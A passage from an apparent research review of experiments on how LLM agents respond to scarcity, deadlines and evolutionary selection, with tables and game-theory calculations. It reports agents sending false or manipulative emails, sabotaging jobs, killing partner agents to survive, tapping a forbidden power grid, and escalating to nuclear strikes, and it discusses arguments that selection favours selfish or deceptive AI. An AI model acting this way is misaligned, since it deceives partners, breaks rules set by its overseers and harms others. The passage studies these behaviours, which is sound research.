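| **Rounds Qwen3.5-9B stayed active** | 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| **Times several models chose one job, per run** | 12.8 | 17.2 | 8.6 | 10.0 |
| **Donations as a share of Gemma4-E4B's actions** | 0% | 0% | 29% | 24% |

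The goal made far more difference than the number of jobs. Models told to maximise their own energy did not donate, whether or not jobs were scarce, and the most generous model under the group goal gave only slightly less often when they were. Scarcity helped two of the small models under the group goal. They had been spending more energy than they earned, but with fewer jobs to choose from, they spent less on deciding and earned more than they spent. Each condition had only five runs, so small differences, such as Qwen3.5-9B's longer survival, may be due to chance.

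The risk of running out of energy did affect whether models donated it. When Hansen and colleagues stopped charging larger models more energy, no model ran out, and none donated, even under the group goal. Donations were a way to revive a partner, so without shortages the models had no need to make them. In another variant, a model could use a little energy to sabotage a job so that no one earned anything from it. Only one of the five models did this, four times in all, and only when maximising its own energy.

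Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, reports that moderate pressure produces the most cooperation. The title refers to the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, under which people and animals perform best at medium stress. Sixteen agents, all running the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gathered food on a grid and could trade with or attack one another. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food per turn and died if it ran out. The last two rows of the table convert the totals to rates.

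| Food paid per turn | 2 | 2 (repeat) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trades** | 11 | 12 | 12 | 29 | 16 | 8 |
| **Attacks** | 76 | 85 | 63 | 61 | 39 | 19 |
| **Turns played** | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 58 | 20 |
| **Trades per 10 turns** | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| **Attacks per 10 turns** | 12.7 | 14.2 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 9.5 |

Total trades peak at a cost of 5. They fall at 7 mostly because the game ended after 20 turns, when nearly all the agents had died. While the game lasted, agents under the highest pressure traded about twice as often per turn as those under the lowest. Attacks became somewhat less frequent, partly because fewer agents remained to fight. Almost every level had only one run, so the shape of the curve is unknown, but these figures give no sign that scarcity made agents more aggressive.

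In another game, survival was easy and agents competed to reproduce instead. They made no attacks, compared with 76 and 85 in the two survival games with the same food cost. The games differed in other ways, including the size of the grid and the actions available, so the rules as a whole may explain the difference in attacks.

### Low stock and misleading emails

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of scarcity in the vending machine competition Vending-Bench Arena. They collected 2,583 emails that agents sent each other in 20 runs with 13 models. A language model judged each email, and software checked factual claims against the simulation's records. Together they classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned because they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion.

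The odds that an email was misaligned were 1.58 times as high when the sender's stock was in the lowest quarter for that run. For an agent that would otherwise send such emails 12.6% of the time, this would raise the rate to about 19%. But the result depends on the judge. The odds ratio fell to 1.36 with a judge from Google and 1.31 with one from OpenAI, and neither was clearly different from 1 (no effect). It was 1.10 under the strictest count, which required all three judges to agree. A majority vote among the judges did support the effect. Overall, the evidence is suggestive but weak.

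Falling revenue had no detectable effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one. The effect of others' behaviour was clearer than that of either kind of shortage. The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high if any of the last five emails from a partner had been misaligned.

An agent that is short of stock has more to gain by misleading a partner that might supply it, and it may also be too busy to check its facts. Li and colleagues can't tell which explains the link. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims. Among the 131 such emails with a usable summary of the sender's reasoning, the main judge found no stated intent to deceive. This fits carelessness better than deliberate deception, though summaries can leave out intent.

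Li and colleagues found 137 false claims about payments, all from agents that had already read their bank records. In 73% of these cases, the agent had read them within the previous simulated day. A useful test would show agents the correct figures just before they write. If low stock then no longer affected their claims, the cause would probably be limited attention. If agents short of stock still changed the figures in their own favour, incentives would be the better explanation.

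### Deadlines

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a known last round removes the reason to cooperate in any round. In bargaining, a deadline can also turn a gradual loss into a certain one. Suppose A, in the earlier bargaining example, keeps the whole prize of 100 if nothing changes before the deadline. B then gets 0 by waiting and expects 25 from fighting, so it should fight just before the deadline. A can prevent the fight by offering B more than 25 in time, if B can trust the offer.

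Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* included nine open-ended games and twelve with a stated deadline. The models chose from 30 described actions, which Payne scored on a scale where 125 meant nuclear signalling, 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained, with a median peak of 175, and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, its median peak rose to 900 and it won six games out of eight. Claude Sonnet 4 peaked at around 850 in both kinds of game, but its wins fell from six out of six without a deadline to two out of six with one.

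GPT-5.2's opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered a broad nuclear campaign on the last turn, when Google's Gemini 3 Flash had predicted a conventional attack. In another game, Claude was close to total victory with two turns left. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

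Three deadline games reached all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose actions scored at 725 and 950, and the simulation raised both to 1,000, the score for all-out nuclear war, because it sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents. GPT-5.2's own choices still escalated much further than in any open-ended game.

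The comparison does not isolate the effect of time, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without. The open-ended games concerned alliances and the rise and decline of great powers. The deadline games included a struggle for a regime's survival and a crisis in which each side feared a first strike. GPT-5.2 may have reacted to these higher stakes as well as to the deadline. Payne argues that the change was consistent across scenarios, but settling the question would require playing the same crisis with and without a deadline. Half of the deadline games also ended more than two turns early, so last-minute desperation can't explain what happened in all of them.

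The models also made no concessions in any game, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. The side that was behind never settled for less, and its rival never offered it a reason to. If A and B behave this way in the bargaining example, a deadline leads to war even though 30 units of value remain for them to share.

Agents do not always behave worse as the end approaches. In Vending-Bench Arena, the odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10% for every 30 simulated days. Li and colleagues had expected a rise, partly because people often defect as a known end approaches. The overall decline could hide a brief rise in the final days, but it makes it unlikely that agents grew more ruthless over the year. A vending business also keeps its profit at the end, whereas a model that was behind in Payne's crises lost everything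 when time ran out.

### Incentives, attention or stories

Changing the wording of agents' instructions can change how they respond to scarcity, even when the payoffs stay the same. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no outside source of more. Every step used up energy, and an agent with none left died. Each agent could give energy to the other, or kill it and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the instructions called the situation a game.

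The payoffs were identical, so incentives alone can't explain the change. Concern for a victim the model believed was real can't explain it either, because that should have made the model attack less without the word "game". A model continuing a survival story might behave this way. But judging by the percentages, each condition seems to have had only six trials, in which case chance would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. The other models varied widely, so if stories drive these choices, different models have learned to continue them differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials under both wordings, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually shared its energy.

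*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) ran the opposite test, keeping the story the same and changing how much agents needed. Four copies of a model were asked to survive for 13 turns on limited power. They could draw from a shared battery or from a forbidden grid that, according to the instructions, supplied hospitals and homes. In the scarce version, all four could survive by taking 2.5 units each from the battery. In the other two versions, they started with enough power to survive without taking any.

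Qwen2.5-72B broke the rules by tapping the grid an average of 31 times per game when power was scarce and 20 times when it was most plentiful, so about two thirds of its rule-breaking continued even when survival didn't require it. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid, however scarce power was. Scarcity significantly changed how often five of the 11 models broke the rules. Almost none of the models shared power, even when they had plenty. The models are now old, but the results suggest that scarcity mostly strengthens or weakens tendencies that a model already has.

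Neither study tests limited attention, because neither changed how much room agents had to think. The turn-budget experiment comes closer. Its coding tasks involve no threat to survival, and only the number of turns changed, so survival is unlikely to explain why favours disappeared. To separate attention from incentives, researchers could keep the four-turn limit but let owners do favours without using a turn. Owners that had been saving turns for their own work should then start helping again, while owners that had overlooked the request should not.

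## Which behaviour spreads over many generations

When users and companies keep the AI agents that do well and replace the rest, a kind of agent that earns more can become common even if no agent changes its behaviour or tries to spread. How agents reason then matters only if it affects which agents are kept. Users and companies could replace agents that calculate well if agents that follow a crude habit earn more.

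### A market that selects without anyone planning it

Selection can change a population of agents that have no information about their incentives. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents solve arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

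In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent needed to be right 80% of the time to break even. In another, errors cost nothing, but an agent paid 1 for every token (a word or part of one) it wrote, so it broke even at 100 tokens per answer. Agents with a negative balance went bankrupt, and the researchers replaced each of them with a new agent. The new agent's prompt was an altered copy of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude made the alterations, and its instructions contained nothing about the market. The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory.

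The researchers also ran a control without selection, in which they replaced two agents at random each round and no money changed hands. Any trend in the control must come from chance or from the way Claude rewrites prompts. They ran each version ten times.

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors cost 500** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
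| **Each token costs 1** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **Control** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

When tokens cost money, accuracy fell sharply, although the market had no reward or penalty for accuracy. Agents that wrote less made more mistakes, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. One surviving prompt began "You are a silent calculator", and another included "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder.

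Accuracy also seemed to rise in the control, perhaps by chance or perhaps because Claude tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. Without the control, the whole improvement in the first market would have looked like the result of selection. Selection may not explain the longer answers in that market at all, since the difference from the control could be due to chance.

These agents never dealt with one another, so the experiment doesn't test cooperation directly. But it shows how a market could remove cooperation without punishing it. If considerate agents also tend to be slower, for example because they check with others before acting, a market that charges for time will select against them.

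### Hendrycks's case that competition favours selfish systems

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection will shape AI systems and tend to make them selfish. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies build many different ones, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that sell.

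Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the first agent's options, plus some profitable illegal ones. It may seldom use them, but over many decisions it will earn more. Other companies then copy it or lose business. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because less careful developers' agents will replace its own.

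Hendrycks expects other traits to spread in the same way. Users may keep a system that only appears useful. A system built into a company's daily operations is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to survive. AI generations could also be far shorter than human ones, which would leave people little time to respond.

Selection might still produce AI systems that cooperate with one another. Agents can gain by returning favours, and groups that work well together can outcompete groups that do not. But Hendrycks argues that AI systems would stop trading favours with people once people had little to offer, much as people do not trade favours with ravens. Groups that include people might also lose to groups made up only of AI systems. So even strong evidence that agents cooperate with one another would not show that they will treat people well.

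The argument about weaker constraints depends on how often rule-breaking succeeds. If breaking a rule earns an agent 10 and getting caught costs it 100 in fines and lost customers, the agent profits from breaking the rule only if it gets caught less than one time in ten. Competition under strict enforcement would select for agents that obey.

### Breeders and wild populations

Lewontin's conditions do not determine which traits spread. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. Dogs meet the conditions because they vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by not letting aggressive dogs reproduce. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks's conclusion assumes blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses who reproduces. At present, people decide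 which AI systems to train, release and withdraw.

They add that competition does not always make dangerous technology more dangerous. Flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because accidents drove customers away and regulators set standards. Nuclear power also became safer over time. But they accept that AI systems have many more uses than aircraft and are harder to understand, which makes it harder to regulate every way they could fail. Domestication does not guarantee safety either, since an army could breed AI systems to kill.

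An AI system might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness the argument is supposed to explain. However, a bad trait can spread without any agent hiding it. Breeders can choose only among traits they can see, so if buyers can't tell a useful system from one that only looks useful, both will sell. In the arithmetic market, people set the rules and controlled all reproduction, yet accuracy fell to 10%, so controlling reproduction is not enough if people reward the wrong thing.

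Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection comes from an open environment. Boudry thinks they overstate how close AI is to a dangerous form of evolution. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that uncertainty is no reason to postpone precautions against grave and irreversible harm.

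In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that excessive caution also does harm. He also argues that a language model in use gains nothing from deceiving anyone, because whether the deception works has no effect on the model's future copying. This seems too strong. If a business keeps the agent that brings in the most money and drops the others, deception that brings in money helps that agent's model and instructions spread. The developer may still notice and remove the behaviour, as Anthropic did when it dropped the training that had contributed to Claude's dishonesty in business.

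Both sides agree that the most dangerous case is one where AI systems copy themselves and compete for resources without human control. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), which defends the comparison with breeding, calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in biology. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But there is no sharp line between breeding and an open ecosystem, and *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) points out that regulators can't act on the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

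### Replicator dynamics

Marginal Revolution's blog post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) responded to Hendrycks by asking why he relied on verbal argument when biology and economics have many formal models. The simplest of these is replicator dynamics, in which a type's share of the population grows if it earns more than average and shrinks if it earns less.

Suppose a large population contains only tit-for-tat players and constant defectors. They meet in random pairs and play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and get 30 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, they get 0 and 5 respectively in the first round and 1 each in the other nine, for totals of 9 and 14. Two defectors get 10 each.

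| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat scores** | 30 | 9 |
| **A constant defector scores** | 14 | 10 |

If *x* is the share of tit-for-tat players, they average 30*x* + 9(1 − *x*) = 9 + 21*x*, and defectors average 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*) = 10 + 4*x*. In replicator dynamics, *x* changes at the rate

*x*(1 − *x*)[(9 + 21*x*) − (10 + 4*x*)] = *x*(1 − *x*)(17*x* − 1).

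Tit-for-tat therefore spreads when its share is above 1/17, or about 6%, because it scores so well against its own kind. It dies out when its share is below that. If each type leaves copies in proportion to its score, a share of 10% grows to 10.6% in the next generation, and a share of 50% grows to 62%. A share of 5% shrinks to 4.9%.

The threshold depends on how long matches last. For matches of *n* rounds, where *n* is at least 2, it is 1/(2*n* − 3). Tit-for-tat therefore needs a third of the population when matches last three rounds, but only about 0.5% when they last 100. In a one-round match, tit-for-tat cooperates and has no chance to retaliate, so defectors always earn more.

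Tit-for-tat can still decline after it has taken over a population. Agents that always cooperate also score 30 against it, so selection doesn't remove them, and their share may grow by chance. A defector scores 50 against each of these cooperators, so once they exceed 4/9 of the population, a rare defector averages more than 30 and begins to spread. Agents that know the length of the match can also score 32 instead of 30 against a tit-for-tat player by playing tit-for-tat for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth.

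The same mathematics can describe imitation. A strategy can spread without agents dying or reproducing if users tend to adopt their neighbours' agents when those agents earn more. The model leaves out chance, which can decide the outcome in a small population, and includes only the strategies that someone has put into it.

### When scoring against rivals rewards spite

In a small population, an agent can get ahead by taking a loss if its rivals lose more on average. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point to make one rival lose 3. In a population of *N* agents, the others' average score falls by 3/(*N* − 1). The agent gains on them only if this exceeds its own 1-point loss, which requires *N* to be less than 4.

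With two agents, the spiteful one gains 2 points on its rival. With three, it gains half a point on the average of the other two. With four, it gains nothing, and with 100 it falls almost a full point behind the average of the others, because 98 of them benefit from the attack without giving up any points. More generally, if an attack takes *c* points from the attacker and *h* points from one rival, the attacker gains on the average of its rivals only when the number of agents, *N*, is less than 1 + *h*/*c*.

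Whether spite spreads depends on how many agents the selection process compares at once. A developer might test thousands of agents in pairs and keep the winner of each pair. Giving up 1 point to make the opponent lose 3 would then help an agent win, even in a large population. Tit-for-tat, which never outscores an opponent, would do badly in such a contest. If the developer instead added up each agent's points against all its opponents, as Axelrod did in his tournaments, spite would mostly help agents outside the match.

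By contrast, an attack that hurts every rival can improve an agent's relative standing in a population of any size. If the agent loses 1 by overloading a shared service and everyone else loses 3, it gains 2 relative to each of them.

### Feedback between behaviour and a shared resource

As heavy use of a shared service spreads, the payoff for heavy use can change. Suppose the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 apply when the service is at full capacity. When the capacity is exhausted, the payoffs for heavy and restrained use swap, because most of a heavy user's requests fail and it still has to pay for them, while a restrained user's few requests get through. At capacities in between, each payoff is a weighted average of its values in these two cases.

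Heavy users then earn more whenever capacity is above half, so they spread and capacity falls. Below half, restrained users earn more and begin to spread. Once there are enough of them, capacity recovers and heavy users earn more again, so cooperation keeps rising and falling without any change in the rules.

Joshua Weitz and colleagues published a general model of this kind in 2016, in which cooperators restore a resource and defectors run it down. They called the resulting cycle of depletion and recovery an oscillating tragedy of the commons. The cycle occurs only for some payoffs. For example, if defecting still earns more than cooperating when the resource is exhausted, cooperators don't spread and the resource doesn't recover.

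Researchers who follow such a population for only a short time could mistake one phase of the cycle for a lasting trend. The cycle requires a resource that can recover, and some resources cannot once agents have used them up.

### Selection in large and small groups

Willis and colleagues tested selection on strategies written by three language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model for strategies under a "collective" attitude, which puts the group's welfare first, and a "selfish" one. The models described each strategy in words and then wrote it as a program. They produced 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, for a total of 9,216 programs.

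The programs played three games of 20 rounds. One was the public goods game with a doubled pot. In another, a disaster struck unless at least half the group contributed. In the third, players took from a common stock, which grew back completely if all held back. If all took heavily when the stock was full, they permanently destroyed it in a single round. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not who.

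The researchers then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. After every four games, each user compared results with another user chosen at random and might copy that user's choices. The chance of copying was 50% if the two had earned the same, and 73% if the other user had the highest possible score and the first had the lowest. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times, for 2,000 generations each time. In the next table, welfare is 0% at the lowest total the group could earn and 100% at the highest.

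| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| **Disaster** | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| **Common stock** | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish users took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. GPT's selfish strategies made up 65% of the final population in the public goods game. Selection favoured these strategies for what they earned in mixed groups, even though groups consisting only of them earned close to the lowest possible total.

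Selection between groups can explain why small groups did better. Suppose that in one round of the public goods game, one group has three contributors and one free-rider, and another has four free-riders. In the first group, each contributor gets 1.5 and the free-rider gets 2.5. In the second, everyone gets 1. The contributors earn less than the free-rider in their own group, but more than the 1.3 that free-riders average across both groups.

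This works only if contributors often end up together. When half of all users are collective, a random group of four contains only collective users one time in 16. For a group of 64, the chance is less than one in a billion billion. Willis and colleagues think this probably explains their result, but a contributor also loses more in a group of 64, getting back only about 3% of each contribution.

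In the disaster game, collective users did worse than selfish ones even in small groups. Collective strategies often contributed more than was needed, so a selfish agent could safely skip its contribution and earn more. The results depend on how strongly users prefer higher earners, but large groups were riskier in every setting that Willis and colleagues tried.

### Selection between agents that meet in pairs

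Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found almost the opposite when agents played long matches in pairs. The four models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in response to three kinds of prompt: a direct request, a story without game theory terms, and a request to criticise and rewrite its first attempt. This gave 12 combinations of model and prompt, with 25 strategies for each attitude. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

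Selection followed a Moran process, a standard model of small populations. At each step, one agent leaves a copy, which replaces a random agent. Agents with higher scores are more likely to leave a copy. Eventually only one attitude is left. The study simulated 12 agents and ran the process 500 times for each combination and starting population.

With four agents of each attitude at the start, cooperative agents took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations. Neutral agents narrowly led in the other two. Those neutral strategies nearly always cooperated with one another, so aggression lost in every case. The next table compares how often aggressive agents took over with how often they would have by chance, if scores made no difference.

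| Starting population | Aggressive takeovers by chance | Aggressive takeovers across the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal numbers** | 33% | 2% to 27% |
| **Equal numbers, with errors** | 33% | 14% to 40% |
| **Two thirds aggressive** | 67% | 12% to 65% |
| **Two thirds aggressive, with errors** | 67% | 52% to 77% |

Errors flipped an agent's move to the opposite one 10% of the time. When most agents started out aggressive and errors were common, aggressive agents usually won, but they won more often than the 67% expected by chance in only three of the 12 combinations. Errors mostly removed the advantage of cooperation, and gave aggression a clear advantage in only a few cases.

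Rewriting made aggressive strategies more competitive. Claude's aggressive strategies took over in 2% of runs when it wrote them in response to a direct request, and in 23% when it had also criticised and rewritten them. The rewritten strategies averaged 2.43 points per round against each other, up from 1 before. Two players can't reach that average unless they cooperate in almost half of their moves, so these strategies, though labelled aggressive, did better partly by cooperating.

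In an older experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), agents played a game in which they could give resources to one another. The best-performing half of each generation survived and gave advice to the newcomers. Over ten generations, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, those built on GPT-4o became less generous, and those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable increase in generosity. The experiment had no control without selection, so the advice itself may have caused these changes, regardless of which agents survived.

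### Why the experiments point in opposite directions

The choice of model can't fully explain these differences. GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the selfish strategies that took over two of the large-group games, and it also produced the highest rate of cooperative takeovers in the paired matches, at 70%. The two studies worded their requests differently, but the conditions of play differed much more.

The evidence is strongest for group size, because Willis and colleagues varied it while keeping the models and games the same. A calculation like the one for tit-for-tat shows how large the effect can be. Suppose some agents contribute to a doubled pot in the first of 20 rounds, and afterwards only if everyone contributed in the previous round. The rest never contribute. In random groups of four, the conditional contributors earn more than the free-riders once they make up about 30% of the population. In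 groups of 64, they must make up about 95%, because a single free-rider ends cooperation. Agents with more forgiving strategies would keep contributing, but the free-rider could then exploit them.

Anonymity makes cooperation harder to sustain. An agent that retaliates in an anonymous group by no longer contributing punishes everyone, including those who cooperated, whereas retaliation in a two-agent match hits only the defector. Repeated pairing also gives cooperators time to recover their early losses. A tit-for-tat player that meets a defector for 1,000 rounds does only slightly worse than another defector would, and it gains about 2,000 points whenever it meets another tit-for-tat player instead.

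Cooperation can spread when an agent's cooperation makes its partners more likely to cooperate too. Hintze and Adami (2024) tested this in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, using a model where AI agents replaced some of the players around each evolving player. Forcing the AI agents to cooperate did not make the players evolve to cooperate, because a player got the same benefit from the AI agents if it defected. When the AI agents copied the player's own choice, cooperation evolved much more easily. If contributions are doubled and shared equally, a player in a group of four gains by contributing when at least a third of the others copy its move. In a group of 64, about half must do so.

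The outcome also depends on what people copy. In the example with two groups of four, a user who copies the highest earner will copy the free-rider, who got 2.5. A company that compares whole teams will copy the one with three contributors, which earned 7 in total while the other earned 4. Choosing by team results therefore favours agents that help their teammates. It may also favour collusion against outsiders. Hendrycks points out that competition between groups rewards kindness within a group and hostility towards others.

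Enforceable agreements can make cooperation spread instead of free-riding even when agents do not meet repeatedly, as Tewolde and colleagues calculated for contracts. If a contract makes free-riders compensate contributors, free-riders lose the advantage that lets them spread. In a large anonymous group, someone would first have to identify the free-riders. The operator of a shared service could do this by recording how much each account uses, even if the agents never learn who the others are.
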